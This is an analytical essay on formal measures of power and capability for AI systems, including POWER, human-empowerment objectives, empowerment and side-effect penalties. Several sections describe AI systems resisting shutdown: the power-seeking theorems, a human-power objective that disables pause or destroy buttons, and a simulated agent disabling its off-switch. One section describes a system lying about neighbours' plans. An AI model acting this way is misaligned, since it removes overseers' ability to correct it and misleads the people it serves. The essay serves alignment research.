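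A measure of all-purpose advantage should track what is useful for most purposes, so it isn't a fault that power is useful by definition. The substantive claim is that particular things, such as money or processors, increase a particular agent's power. Rawls faced the same question about primary goods.

Triviality is a bigger problem if one wants to predict behaviour. Gallow points out that being a billionaire would help with many ends, but a rational person won't necessarily try to become one, because the attempt takes time and may fail. In Gallow's model, where desires are drawn at random, rational agents tend to favour choices that leave less to chance, preserve their present desires or allow more choices later. Gallow finds no such tendency to seek resources or to improve their own thinking.

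### From measuring power to predicting behaviour

Turner and colleagues also use their framework to predict what agents will do. They prove that, for most rearrangements of any reward function, an agent that maximises its long-run average reward will do at least as well by ending up somewhere other than any given state in which it would stay for ever. If being switched off is such a state, the agent will usually prefer to stay on. In the video game Pac-Man, for instance, most reward functions favour avoiding the ghosts, even though few of them resemble the game's actual scoring, because a player who dies can reach only the "game over" screen instead of thousands of other states. Turner and colleagues suggest that, for the same reason, an intelligent agent in the real world would generally stop people from deactivating it if it could.

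Thorstad doubts that rearranging a real agent's rewards tells us much about it. Suppose the dead end is worth 3 to an agent, the two places in the left-hand room are worth 2 each, the two on the right are worth 1 each, and everything else is worth 0. This agent will choose the dead end, which means switching itself off. Only one in eight of the possible rearrangements puts the 3 on the dead end, but the agent acts on the goal it has. Similarly, someone who would help an old lady across the street could instead rob, blackmail or murder her. Most rearrangements of that person's values favour a crime, but this gives us no reason to expect the person to commit one.

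The number of bad arrangements matters only if training could easily have produced them. In the 2024 paper, Thorstad uses the term "designer neutrality" for the assumption that designers have little influence over what training produces. Turner and colleagues partly disagree with that assumption. They say that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking. How hard it is depends on training methods, so we can't find out by counting arrangements. Counting gives a reasonable first guess about an agent whose origins are unknown, but it should carry less weight the more we know about how the agent was built.

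Thorstad also objects that such models use simple reinforcement learning to describe agents clever enough to overpower humanity, which he calls a "wise fool" problem. Turner's dissertation answers a related worry by extending the results from perfect decision-makers to a wide range of imperfect ones. It also shows that the share of possible settings that lead an agent to seek power grows with the amount of power at stake. However, this is still a count of settings, so it does not answer the objection about how likely each of them is.

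Finally, Thorstad argues that the theorems fall well short of showing that AI systems will try to disempower people. An agent that resists being switched off need not want to rule the world, and being in a better position to achieve one's goals is just as helpful to an agent that wants to save the whales. He compares this with money, which he would find useful but would not rob a bank to get. He seems right, but this does not count against POWER as a measure of what an agent could do, because we can know what an agent is able to do without predicting what it will do.

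A high score for one agent also does not show that anyone else has lost power. Tarsney imagines friends ordering a pizza who are so deferential that each would accept whatever any of the others suggested. Each therefore has absolute power over the toppings. When agents want different things and will not defer to each other, one agent's gain is more likely to be another's loss, but Turner and colleagues say that they do not yet formally understand when or why seeking POWER takes it from others. To find out how much power people have lost through an AI system's actions, one has to measure their power as well as the system's.

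## Can people's capabilities be written as a quantity for an AI system to protect?

Researchers can turn people's capabilities into a quantity for an AI system to protect, but a recent attempt gives every possible goal the same weight, whether or not it is worth pursuing. In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, Heitzig and Potham (2026) propose that an AI system should aim to increase people's power to attain goals and distribute that power fairly among them. They say the capability approach inspired their measure, and they credit Sen. The paper develops an earlier version, *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025).

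Heitzig and Potham's system estimates how well each person could achieve any of a wide range of goals she might have. It doesn't infer people's actual goals, because these change and are hard to infer from behaviour. POWER also covers many possible goals, but Turner and colleagues designed it to measure an AI agent's position, whereas Heitzig and Potham measure the position of the people around the system.

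### From goals to bits

The system needs a model of the world that contains the possible states, what everyone can do in each, and what is likely to follow. It then calculates each person's individual human power in stages.

A *goal* is a set of states. "Being in the library" is the set of all states of the town in which a person is in the library, whatever else is going on. Every state has to belong to at least one possible goal.

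For each goal, *C* is the person's chance of attaining it if it were her goal, reduced for delay. It is 1 if the goal already holds and 0 if she has no chance. Otherwise it is γ times the expected value of *C* one step later, where γ is a discount rate, as in POWER. If γ is 0.9, a goal she is certain to attain in three steps has a *C* of 0.73. Heitzig and Potham's axioms require *C* to depend only on how likely each course of events is, and to rise if the prospects at the next step improve. Heitzig and Potham choose the simplest of several formulas that satisfy these axioms.

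Individual human power, *I*, combines the chances for all the goals:

*I* = log₂(*C*₁^ζ + *C*₂^ζ + …).

The main axioms behind this formula are:

- **Neutrality.** Only the chances count, not which goals they belong to.
- **Unreachable goals.** Adding a goal that a person has no chance of attaining does not change her power.
- **Reliability.** Moving some chance from a goal she is less likely to attain to one she is more likely to attain increases her power. Chances of 20% and 80% are therefore better than 40% and 60%, which requires ζ to be greater than 1.
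- **Delay.** Multiplying all the chances by the same factor does not change which of two positions gives more power. This is why the formula raises each chance to a fixed power.
- **Independent parts.** If two parts of a person's life do not affect each other, her power is the sum of her power in each. Someone who can choose any of two breakfasts and any of four films has eight combinations, and the logarithm makes this 1 + 2 = 3 bits.

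If ζ is 2, and we ignore delay and any goal that already holds, a person who can attain either of two goals for certain has log₂(1 + 1), or 1 bit. A person who has an even chance of attaining whichever of four goals she picks has log₂(4 × ¼), or 0 bits, the same as someone who can attain only one goal for certain. If ζ were 1.5, she would have half a bit.

Heitzig and Potham defend the exponent 2 by appealing to symmetry. If there are four outcomes and a person fully controls which one happens, she has 2 bits. If chance alone decides, each outcome has a probability of ¼ whatever she does, and an exponent of 2 gives her −2 bits. This argument is not very strong, because it relies on negative values, which cannot occur if some goal always holds, as their own framework requires. The logarithm has a firmer basis. Heitzig and Potham called that choice "somewhat arbitrary" in 2025, but the later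 paper derives it from the axiom about independent parts.

### Combining people

An AI system that helps only one person may weaken others. In *When Assisting One Disempowers Another*, Yang, Cakmak and colleagues (2025) simulated small grid worlds in which an assistant moved boxes to help a user while a bystander pursued her own goals. They trained the assistant to increase the user's influence over future states. In 27% to 96% of the worlds, depending on the set-up, this left the bystander with less influence than she had with a reference assistant.

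Heitzig and Potham therefore combine everyone's power into a total:

*P* = −log₂(2^(−ξ*I*₁) + 2^(−ξ*I*₂) + …).

Their axioms require that the total not depend on who holds which level of power, and that it rise when power moves from a more powerful person to a less powerful one without reversing their order. Adding a person with unlimited power must leave the total unchanged, so that the system concentrates on people who lack power. The parameter ξ sets how strongly the total favours equality.

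For example, suppose that Ann and Ben have equal incomes and their town has four public buildings. Ann can get into all four, but Ben can get into only one, because the others have no ramps. If getting into each building is a goal, Ann has 2 bits and Ben has 0. For the same money, the council could keep two buildings open and fit both with ramps, so that Ann and Ben would have 1 bit each. With ξ = 1, the totals are:

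- four buildings, one with a ramp: −log₂(¼ + 1) = −0.32
- two buildings, both with ramps: −log₂(½ + ½) = 0

A system that ran the council's budget would therefore choose the two accessible buildings. Someone who compared only incomes would find Ann and Ben equal either way. Ann loses two goals under this choice, while Ben gains only one. This difference disappears on a logarithmic scale, where the step from one goal to two is as large as the step from two to four.

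Heitzig and Potham also prove a limit on sacrificing one person for others. If *k* is no more than 2^ξ − 1, no gain to *k* other people who have 1 bit each can make up for reducing someone from 1 bit to 0. They acknowledge that this may seem extreme and defend it by appealing to minimal individual rights. But in a large population, the protection is weak unless ξ is large. With ξ = 1, the system may take away one person's last choice if this raises two others from 1 bit to 3 bits each. To rule out such trades in a city of 100,000, ξ would have to be at least 16.6. As ξ increases, the ranking approaches Rawls's difference principle, with individual human power in place of primary goods.

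The system also has to consider the future, so Heitzig and Potham add up the results over time. They give less weight to later results, penalise uncertainty, and use a parameter η to penalise large swings in people's power. The higher an action's long-term total, the more likely the system is to take it, but it doesn't always take the action with the highest total. The measure probably misses some aspects of power, and maximising it might destroy them.

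### Where conversion enters

The basic version of POWER assumes a perfect planner. Heitzig and Potham instead model what a person would actually do if she had each goal. In the version they sketch, she acts partly from habit and partly from imperfect planning, guided by social norms and by what she expects others to do. If she has never learned to ride a bicycle, the model gives her a low chance of cycling to work. Other people's behaviour and the state of the roads also affect that chance, so the measure covers all three kinds of conversion factor.

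Suppose the library has a step-free side entrance but no sign, so Ben would find it only half the time. If he can always get into the cinema, he has log₂(1 + ¼), or 0.32 bits. A sign would raise this to 1 bit without changing his income or the building.

The measure also reflects the lack of power of Sen's cheerful man, despite his contentment. He may have stopped wanting to get about, but the system still estimates how likely he would be to succeed if he wanted to.

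Predicting behaviour can understate a person's opportunities, though. Cohen's customer at Fortnum's could buy cheaper food at the market, so his capability set includes doing so. But if the model predicts that habit would keep him at Fortnum's even when he wanted to save money, he counts as having little power to save. That may be a reason to help him, even though he has the opportunity to save.

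In the 2025 version, Heitzig and Potham modelled people as expecting the worst action the system had not ruled out. They did this to encourage the system to make commitments, not because they thought it realistic. The 2026 measure works with any model of human behaviour, so it can use more accurate expectations. Heitzig and Potham prove that the system would still have a reason to commit to a plan, at least when it deals with one perfectly rational person, because she can plan better if she knows what it will do.

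### Menus, mistakes and money

The behaviour model gives the system a reason not to offer people too many options. Suppose a person is 20 times as likely to pick the option she wants as any one of the others. A longer menu includes more of the things she might want but makes her more likely to pick the wrong one. With ζ = 2, her power is highest when there are 19 options.

| Number of options | Chance that she picks the one she wants | Individual human power |
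|---|---|---|
| 5 | 83% | 1.8 bits |
| 19 | 53% | 2.4 bits |
| 100 | 17% | 1.5 bits |

Heitzig and Potham present this result as a way to avoid overwhelming people. It only partly does so, because even with the best menu, the person choosing still makes the wrong choice nearly half the time. If ζ were 3, the best menu would have about ten options, and she would pick the right one 69% of the time.

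A similar calculation shows when the system should ask for confirmation. Suppose a person can order it to do A or B, makes a mistake 10% of the time, and has a discount factor of 0.99. If the system obeys at once, her discounted chance of getting what she wants is 0.89. If it asks her to confirm, she starts again when her answers conflict, and she gets the wrong result only if she makes two mistakes in a row. This raises her discounted chance to 0.964. Asking a second time lowers it slightly, to 0.958, because of the delay. The system therefore asks once, not twice as stated in the 2025 paper.

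The system divides money equally between two people who convert it into power equally well, unless power rises very steeply with money. If they convert it differently, the system gives more to the one who gets less power from it. Suppose there is £10,000 to divide, and each £1,000 gives Ann one bit of power but Ben only half a bit. With ξ = 1, the total is highest if Ann gets £4,000 and Ben gets £6,000, which gives her 4 bits and him 3. A larger ξ would narrow that gap. A system that maximised the plain sum of their bits would give everything to Ann, much as a utilitarian favours the "pleasure-wizard" over the disabled man in Sen's lecture.

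These results are calculations in simple models. In 2025, Heitzig and Potham also ran an experiment in a grid world where a locked door blocked a person's way. In all five training runs, the system learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move aside, without knowing where the person wanted to go. Since there was only one person, the experiment did not test how the system would divide power among people.

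### A system that resists being switched off

The same objective gives the system a reason to protect itself. Heitzig and Potham consider a person who can attain more with the system's help and who may have a button to pause it and another to destroy it. Working buttons add to her power, because stopping the system is one of her possible goals. But if she destroys the system, it can never help her again. They conclude that in most cases the system would disable the destroy button. It would leave the pause button working unless she was too likely to use the buttons or its help was too valuable.

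That exception could cover many useful systems. Suppose ξ and η are both 1, the system's discount rate is 0.99, and only the pause button is in question. If the system's help adds 2 bits, the definition of the measure implies that the system leaves the button on only if she has less than about a one-in-three chance of pausing it at each step. If its help adds 10 bits, the limit is about one in a thousand. Heitzig and Potham's simulation puts the limit at about one in eleven in a 10-bit case, but their proof raises the number of bits to a negative power, whereas the definition raises 2 to a negative multiple of that number.

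Heitzig and Potham doubt that such resistance is clearly undesirable, since it occurs only when it increases human power as they measure it. But the resistance depends on the system's own estimate of how much it helps. If that estimate is too high, the system may disable the button just when people most need to use it.

People may also come to depend on a system that later fails. To discourage this, Heitzig and Potham suggest making the system plan as if it might break down or start working against people.

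### Lies, bad models and the choice of goals

The system may also have a reason to deceive people about one another. Suppose the residents of a street will clear snow from the pavement only if they expect their neighbours to do the same. If each doubts the others, nobody clears it and Ben cannot get out. The system could increase his power by falsely telling everyone that the others have agreed. Heitzig and Potham suggest penalising the system for any gap between what people believe about one another's behaviour and what it expects. This would discourage such lies, but someone would have to decide how large to make the penalty.

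The system's model of people can also be wrong. If it assumes that everyone can follow complicated instructions, the system will overestimate the power of people who cannot, and so will not try to help them. Heitzig and Potham warn of "wishful thinking", where training produces a convenient but inaccurate model. They call for independent researchers to look for such failures before anyone relies on the approach.

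Someone also has to choose the goals. If buying each of 50 brands of washing liquid counts as a separate goal, a shop that stocks them all gives a person 5.6 bits, while a town with 20 occupations gives her 4.3. Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some goals have many more variations than others, and that people could manipulate the list. They suggest deriving the list from what language models have learned about typical human goals, or treating every possible state as a goal. The second method needs no separate list, but its result depends on how the modeller divides the world into states, the difficulty Thorstad illustrates with Dreamland.

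### Goals that people have no reason to value

Crooked Timber's *[CA 02] The helicopter view* (2014) quotes Sen's definition of the capability approach, in which what matters is whether people can do and be what they have "reason to value". Heitzig and Potham's neutrality axiom drops that condition. Their measure is the logarithm of the number of goals when a person can attain every goal on the list for certain, so it ranks positions exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's count does. If each job is a goal, Nadia has 1.6 bits in Colby, 1 bit in Barton and none in Ashby, so the measure ranks Colby first because of two jobs she would hate.

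*A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* (Ratti and Graves, 2025) gives the capability to become a hitman as an example of a harmful capability. Heitzig and Potham's system would count this capability in a person's favour, but it would also count the power that the victims were likely to lose. Their total therefore handles goals that harm others better than goals that are merely worthless.

Defining capabilities without value judgments is sometimes useful. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a researcher who studies domestic violence needs to know whether husbands are able to commit it, a capability nobody should want to protect. But that researcher only describes what people can do, while an AI system with this objective would try to increase whatever it counted, so the choice of which capabilities to count matters much more.

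Even if the designers weight every goal equally, they still have to choose and weigh capabilities, because the weights depend on which goals they list. If they include 50 versions of one goal and a single version of another, they have in effect given the first 50 times the weight. *Capabilities, Lists, and Public Reason* (Sen, 2004) leaves this choosing and weighing to public discussion. The designers could let the public discuss and revise the list, although the measure does not require it.

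Heitzig and Potham also mention a compromise in which the system learns what people probably want and gives those goals more weight. This would stop it from giving much weight to jobs that hardly anyone wants. But it would also bring back the problem of the cheerful man. If disabled people had stopped hoping to get about, the system would learn to give that goal little weight.

Unlike Nussbaum, Heitzig and Potham allow any trade-off within one person's life, although they limit trade-offs between people. Suppose a woman can attain 100 goals for certain, and 20 of them require her to leave home. If a system locked her in and supplied 30 new indoor entertainments, she would have 110 attainable goals, and her power would rise from 6.64 to 6.78 bits. Other effects, such as those on her friends, might count against doing this, but the formula gives no special protection to her freedom of movement.

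### London and Heidari's two conditions

In *Beneficent Intelligence*, London and Heidari (2023) add the values back. They start from Sen's formula for a person's capability set and include a separate term for social conditions, such as transport and dress codes. They then identify the lives in that set that reach a minimum level of each of Nussbaum's ten capabilities. The minimum can be lower for someone whose disability makes the usual level impossible.

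They also look at how well each life fits the person's own considered plans. Her plans may have several dimensions, such as career and family, and nobody has to combine these into a single number. A life is among her best if no other life open to her is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one.

An AI system's effect on a person is then permissible only if it meets two conditions:

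- If she had at least one life above all the minimums, she still has one.
- For each of her best lives, she still has one that is at least as good on every dimension.

The system that locks the woman in would fail the first condition if no life at home could reach the minimum for, say, affiliation or control over her environment. It would fail the second if no life indoors was as good as the best life she could have by going out. The new entertainments could not make up for either failure.

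London and Heidari also distinguish trivial from meaningful benefits. A voice-controlled speaker that saves someone from reaching for her phone adds an option, but for many people it does little to help them live as they want. A system that helps an older man with early cognitive decline plan meals, shop within his budget and keep cooking may preserve his independence or an activity he loves. Heitzig and Potham's measure has no such distinction, although a designer could introduce one through the choice of goals.

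The council's choice shows a drawback of this approach. If Ann's best life includes swimming every day and the plan would close the pool, the plan fails the second condition, however much it helps Ben. London and Heidari say their model does not settle whose interests should come first, whereas Heitzig and Potham's total always gives an answer. A system that affects thousands of people will often have to choose between their interests.

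They also disagree about deception. London and Heidari treat it as a wrong in its own right, so the extra power Ben gained from the lie about the snow would not be enough to justify it. They also think it is wrong to act for someone's own good without her agreement, unless the act meets strict requirements. In their example, pulling a distracted friend off the wrong train is justified because you know where she wants to go, she has missed a relevant fact, there is no time to tell her, and the interference is slight.

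Heitzig and Potham object that London and Heidari's approach requires a deep understanding of what things mean to people and a list of fundamental capabilities, which is hard to draw up. This is a serious objection to using the two conditions as a machine's objective, but London and Heidari do not propose that. They intend their model as a common vocabulary for people who design AI systems, and expect that automating it would raise serious ethical and technical problems.

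Designers could use both. Heitzig and Potham suggest that a system might help its user in the ordinary way but avoid any action expected to reduce people's long-term power below its present level. The measure would then be a limit rather than a goal, so the system would have less reason to lock anyone in to gain a fraction of a bit. But the limit applies to the total, so one person could still lose a great deal if others gained enough. Designers would have to rule that out separately, for example by checking the system's plans against London and Heidari's first condition.

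## Does counting reachable outcomes rank positions the same way?

Counting the outcomes a person can reach often ranks positions in roughly the same order as measuring how well she can attain her goals. But it can rank a position where she can attain none of her goals above one where she can attain them all. Heitzig and Potham need a list of goals to measure anyone's power, and their choice of goals affects the result. Other researchers avoid such lists by measuring how much an agent can affect the world, whether or not anyone has a use for the effects.

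### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced the best-known measure of this kind in *Empowerment* (2005). They wanted a single quantity that could guide any animal or robot, whatever its body and surroundings. In the board game Othello, players do better on average when they have more moves available. Klyubin and colleagues saw the same pattern in money, which gives a person more options, and in sugar, which gives a bacterium more time to move about and reproduce. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in a survey also called *Empowerment*, ask whether it is better to own a corkscrew than not. Most people would say yes even if they had no bottle to open, much as Rawls first thought that people would want primary goods whatever else they wanted.

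In a world without chance, empowerment is

*E* = log₂(number of distinguishable outcomes the agent can reach in a given number of steps).

Suppose a robot on a grid can move one square north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. In two steps it has 25 sequences of actions, but many of them end on the same square. From the middle of a large empty room it can reach 13 squares (3.7 bits), from a corner six (2.6 bits), and from the dead end of a corridor three (1.6 bits). If it cannot move, it can reach only the square it is on (0 bits).

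When outcomes depend partly on chance, empowerment is the most information that an agent's actions could convey to its later observations. If each of two buttons turns on its own light, a person has 1 bit of empowerment. If each button turns on the wrong light 10% of the time, she has 0.53 bits. If the lights come on at random, she has none, although two outcomes are still possible.

Klyubin and colleagues think empowerment's greatest strength is that nobody has to assign a meaning to the outcomes from outside. They accept that if an animal in a dark cave can produce a flash that its own eyes detect, the flash adds to its empowerment whether or not it is useful. For a single choice where chance plays no part, empowerment ranks positions exactly as Pattanaik and Xu's count of options does, so Sen's objection to counting worthless options applies to it too.

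Counting reachable outcomes still requires deciding which outcomes count as different. Turning a page with the left hand or the right gives two outcomes if we look at the reader's hands, but only one if we look at the book. Recent work makes this choice explicit. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses a "sensor" to select the parts of the future that an agent seeks to control. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) defines empowerment relative to a convention about how finely one can tell outcomes apart.

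Turner and colleagues add that the number of steps is arbitrary, and that looking only at the end point misses some kinds of control. Suppose a traveller can have lunch in either of two towns and spend the night in either of two others. If each lunch town has a road to only one overnight town, and a different one, she has two possible routes. If each has roads to both, she has four. On either map, her empowerment is 1 bit at lunchtime and 1 bit at night. Sen's capability sets differ between the maps because they contain combinations, and so does POWER. Counting whole journeys would also fix empowerment, giving 1 bit on the first map and 2 on the second.

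### Penalties for closing off options

AI safety researchers first used reachable outcomes to prevent accidents. A robot whose only goal is to carry a box across a room may break a vase on the way, because nobody thought to forbid it. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, proposed penalising an agent for putting states of the world out of its own reach. Let *R*(*x*; *s*) be how easily the agent can get from *x* to state *s*. It is 1 if the agent is already there, 0 if it can never get there, and lower the longer the journey. The penalty is the average, over all states *s*, of

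max(*R*(*b*; *s*) − *R*(*x*; *s*), 0),

where *x* is the present state and *b* is the state the world would be in if the agent had done nothing at the last step.

Suppose there are 20 states, and the robot can reach all of them if it does nothing. If pushing a box into a corner puts 12 of them permanently out of reach, the penalty is 12/20, or 0.6, ignoring delay. If pushing it sideways rules out only three, the penalty is 0.15. In a similar simulated world, this penalty led an agent to take a longer route and push the box sideways. A cruder penalty, based only on whether the agent could get back to *b*, did not have this effect because neither push was reversible. It would also have been the same for breaking one vase as for breaking a hundred.

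Unlike empowerment, relative reachability tracks which outcomes the agent has lost. An agent that destroys one option and creates another may have the same empowerment, but it still incurs a penalty for the lost option. If we ignore delay and chance, the penalty is zero only when the agent can still reach everything it could have reached from *b*. This is the inclusion rule that ranked Colby at least as high as Ashby. Otherwise, the penalty counts every lost state equally. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that people value some states much more than others, and suggest learning weights from human feedback.

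*Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) uses goals instead of states. It penalizes an action by the total change in attainable value across a set of extra goals, compared with doing nothing. Suppose there are three such goals, with attainable values of 10, 8 and 2 if the agent does nothing and 10, 5 and 4 if it acts. The changes are 0, 3 and 2, so the penalty is 5. Dividing this by 20, the total attainable value if the agent does nothing, gives 0.25. The agent multiplies that by a caution setting and subtracts the result from its reward for the task.

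Relative reachability is roughly the special case of a goal-based measure with one goal for each state. Counting reachable outcomes therefore amounts to assuming that every outcome is somebody's goal and that all of these goals matter equally.

The choice of goals mattered little for preventing accidents. Turner and colleagues found that as few as five random goals could be enough, because an action that affects one goal tends to affect many. It mattered more whether the penalty counted gains as well as losses. An agent about to be switched off can increase its attainable value by disabling the switch. In a simulated test, the agent did this when the penalty counted only losses, but not when it counted all changes. However, Krakovna and colleagues point out that penalising gains also discourages improvements.

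Both penalties protect what the AI agent can reach, not what people can reach. A robot that locked Ben out of the library but kept the key might receive almost no penalty, because it could always let him back in.

Turner and other colleagues later used attainable value to measure power, which led to POWER. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) keeps the form of the 2019 penalty but replaces its goals with any set of scores, such as the judgements of weaker AI models that monitor a stronger one. Researchers also still use empowerment. Wilson, Albarracin and colleagues (2026), in *Active Inference*, use it to distinguish between simulated agents with no agency, some agency and high agency.

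Others have asked AI systems to increase people's empowerment instead of the systems' own. *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans* (2025) describes a coding assistant that writes the predictable parts of a program and leaves the important design decisions to the programmer, without trying to infer what she wants. This approach helps people only if greater empowerment generally makes them better able to attain their goals.

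### From attainment to influence

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) shows that high individual human power guarantees some empowerment, but high empowerment guarantees nothing about goals. Heitzig also co-wrote the paper that introduced individual human power.

They imagine a person who has one of *N* goals, and an AI system that does not know which. To connect the two measures, they use a third quantity, *goal revelation*, which is how much an observer would learn about her goal by watching what happens. If four goals are equally likely, the observer can learn at most log₂ 4, or 2 bits. The result is a chain of inequalities:

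*B* ≤ *I*(*G*; *ξ*) ≤ *I*(*A* → *ξ*) ≤ *E*

- *B* is a minimum calculated from individual human power. It rises as that power rises, and reaches log₂ *N* when she is certain to attain whichever goal she has.
- *I*(*G*; *ξ*) is goal revelation, the information that the course of events *ξ* carries about her goal *G*.
- *I*(*A* → *ξ*) is the information that her actual actions *A* convey to the course of events.
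- *E* is empowerment, the most information that any behaviour of hers could convey. It covers whole courses of events, so it avoids the traveller's problem.

The first inequality holds because an observer can usually infer a person's goal from what happens if she usually attains it. Suppose she has one of two goals and attains it 90% of the time. An observer who guesses that she wanted whatever she got will be right at least 90% of the time, so events must carry at least 0.53 bits of information about her goal. This assumes that the goals are equally likely and that no course of events satisfies more than one of them. The second inequality holds because her goal can affect events only through her actions. The third holds because her actual behaviour is one of those considered in calculating empowerment.

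### Seven switches and four rooms

Each quantity in the chain can be large while the one before it is zero. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues give the example of a person in a hall who wants to get into one of four rooms and has three steps to do it. There is also a board with seven switches that affect nothing else. An AI system can make either the switches or the doors work, but not both.

If the switches work, she can flip one of the seven or wait at each step. That gives her eight choices per step, and 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible courses of events over three steps. If the doors work, she can enter one of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or wait throughout, which gives 4 × 3 + 1 = 13 possible courses of events.

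| What works | Courses of events | Empowerment | Goal revelation | Rooms she can enter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Switches | 512 | 9 bits | 0 bits | None |
| Doors | 13 | 3.7 bits | 2 bits | All four |

A system that maximised her empowerment would therefore lock the doors and give her the switches. Adding switches widens the gap without limit. With 15 switches, the board would be worth 12 bits.

This is a stronger form of Sen's objection. In his example the dreadful options only tied with the wonderful ones, but here the worthless set ranks higher. Colby offered Nadia the teaching job along with the two she would hate, whereas the board offers nothing that this person wants. An AI system that overrates the board will also act on its mistake, whereas an economist who overrates Colby has only made a bad comparison.

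The system makes this mistake because it has to choose between the board and the doors. If it could make both work, and nothing more happened once she entered a room, she would have 804 possible courses of events, or 9.65 bits. A system maximising empowerment would then open the doors too. But the doors add only 0.65 bits to the board's 9, so the system would give them up for two more switches, which would add 0.97 bits.

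Measuring attainment gives the right answer here only because the designers left the switches off the list of goals. Heitzig and Potham also suggest treating every possible state as a goal. In three steps she can put the board into 64 states, including the starting one, and with the doors working she can be in any of five places. If each of these were a goal and we ignored delay, the board would give her 6 bits of individual human power and the doors only 2.3.

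### Crossed wires

An outcome can also reveal a person's goal without satisfying it. Suppose a lift has a button for each of two floors. Pressing a button takes the passenger to the right floor 90% of the time, and otherwise the lift stays where it is. Anyone watching learns which floor she wanted whenever the lift moves, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If an engineer crosses the wires and she keeps pressing the button for the floor she wants, the lift takes her to the wrong floor 90% of the time. An observer who knows about the wiring still learns 0.9 bits, but she never gets where she wants to go, and the minimum *B* falls from 0.53 bits to zero.

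Empowerment does not change either, because the buttons control the lift as reliably as before. POWER also stays the same, since it is calculated for a passenger who knows the best action and would press the other button. Individual human power falls because it depends on what she would actually do, and it would recover once she discovered the fault. The crossed wires are therefore a problem for people who do not know about them or cannot adapt, which makes this a matter of conversion in Sen's sense.

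The same weakness affects a test that Ruiz-Serra and colleagues propose for AI systems already in use. The test needs two figures from a company's records: how often users get what they want, and how many of the listed goals an average interaction satisfies, intended or not. Suppose there are four goals and each interaction satisfies exactly one. If users succeed 80% of the time, goal revelation is at least 0.96 bits. If they succeed 25% of the time, the rate expected by chance, the guaranteed minimum is zero. But if they never succeed, the minimum is 0.42 bits, because outcomes that consistently avoid a goal also reveal it. The company would have to check that the success rate was above chance before treating high goal revelation as a good result. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues advise against training a system to raise its goal revelation figure, since that would corrupt the measurement.

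### Fifty thousand random positions

The switch and lift cases are designed to make the measures disagree. To test more ordinary cases, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 positions each. In each position, a person takes one of eight actions, and each action leads to one of five outcomes with probabilities set at random. She picks the action most likely to produce the outcome she wants.

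The inequalities held in all 50,000 positions, as the proof requires. Empowerment averaged 0.585 bits, goal revelation 0.497 and the minimum *B* 0.274. *B* ranks these positions in the same order as individual human power, because *B* rises whenever individual human power does. The simulation used an exponent of 1 for individual human power, although Heitzig and Potham's reliability axiom requires an exponent greater than 1.

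| Scores compared | Rank correlation | Pairs of positions in the same order | Environments with the same best position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Empowerment and goal revelation | 0.75 | 88% | 57.8% |
| Goal revelation and *B* | 0.62 | 81% | 41.8% |
| Empowerment and *B* | 0.58 | 79% | |

The agreement about the best position is stronger than Ruiz-Serra and colleagues suggest when they describe it as close to a coin flip, because two random choices among 50 positions would agree only 2% of the time. When the scores disagreed, the disagreement was usually small. The position with the highest *B* was on average at the 96th percentile for goal revelation, and the one with the highest goal revelation was at the 98th percentile for empowerment.

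However, the setup favours agreement. Every outcome is one of the person's possible goals, so there are no irrelevant outcomes, like the switches, to inflate empowerment. She also knows what each action is likely to do. The agreement could disappear if either condition were removed. It also weakened as the environments grew. With 12 actions and eight outcomes, the correlation between empowerment and goal revelation fell to 0.70, and real situations have far more actions and outcomes.

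### The case for counting

The best argument for counting outcomes is that it doesn't require a list of goals, which might leave something out. Suppose the designers of a system never considered that people might want to leave their religion. If the state then made leaving impossible, a measure built on their list would show no loss, whereas a count would show one, provided it distinguished members from former members. A count can also include outcomes that nobody wants yet but someone may want later. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues warn that an AI system that maximises attainment can game the choice of goals, which it can't do if there is no list.

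The choice of which outcomes to distinguish can still bias a count. If we ignored the switches and counted only the person's possible locations, the board would give her 0 bits and the doors would still give her 3.7. Empowerment would then rank the doors higher, but only because we had already decided that the switches didn't matter. Choosing what to observe can therefore affect the ranking in some of the same ways as choosing goals, though it may be easier to agree on what people can notice than on what they should want.

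Counting is better suited to detecting that people have lost options than to deciding which options to give them. If the number of things people can do suddenly falls, someone can check what was lost and judge whether it mattered, even if nobody had listed it beforehand. A version of relative reachability that tracked what people can reach would suit this purpose better than empowerment, because it would still register the loss of an option, such as a door, when people gained new ones, such as switches.
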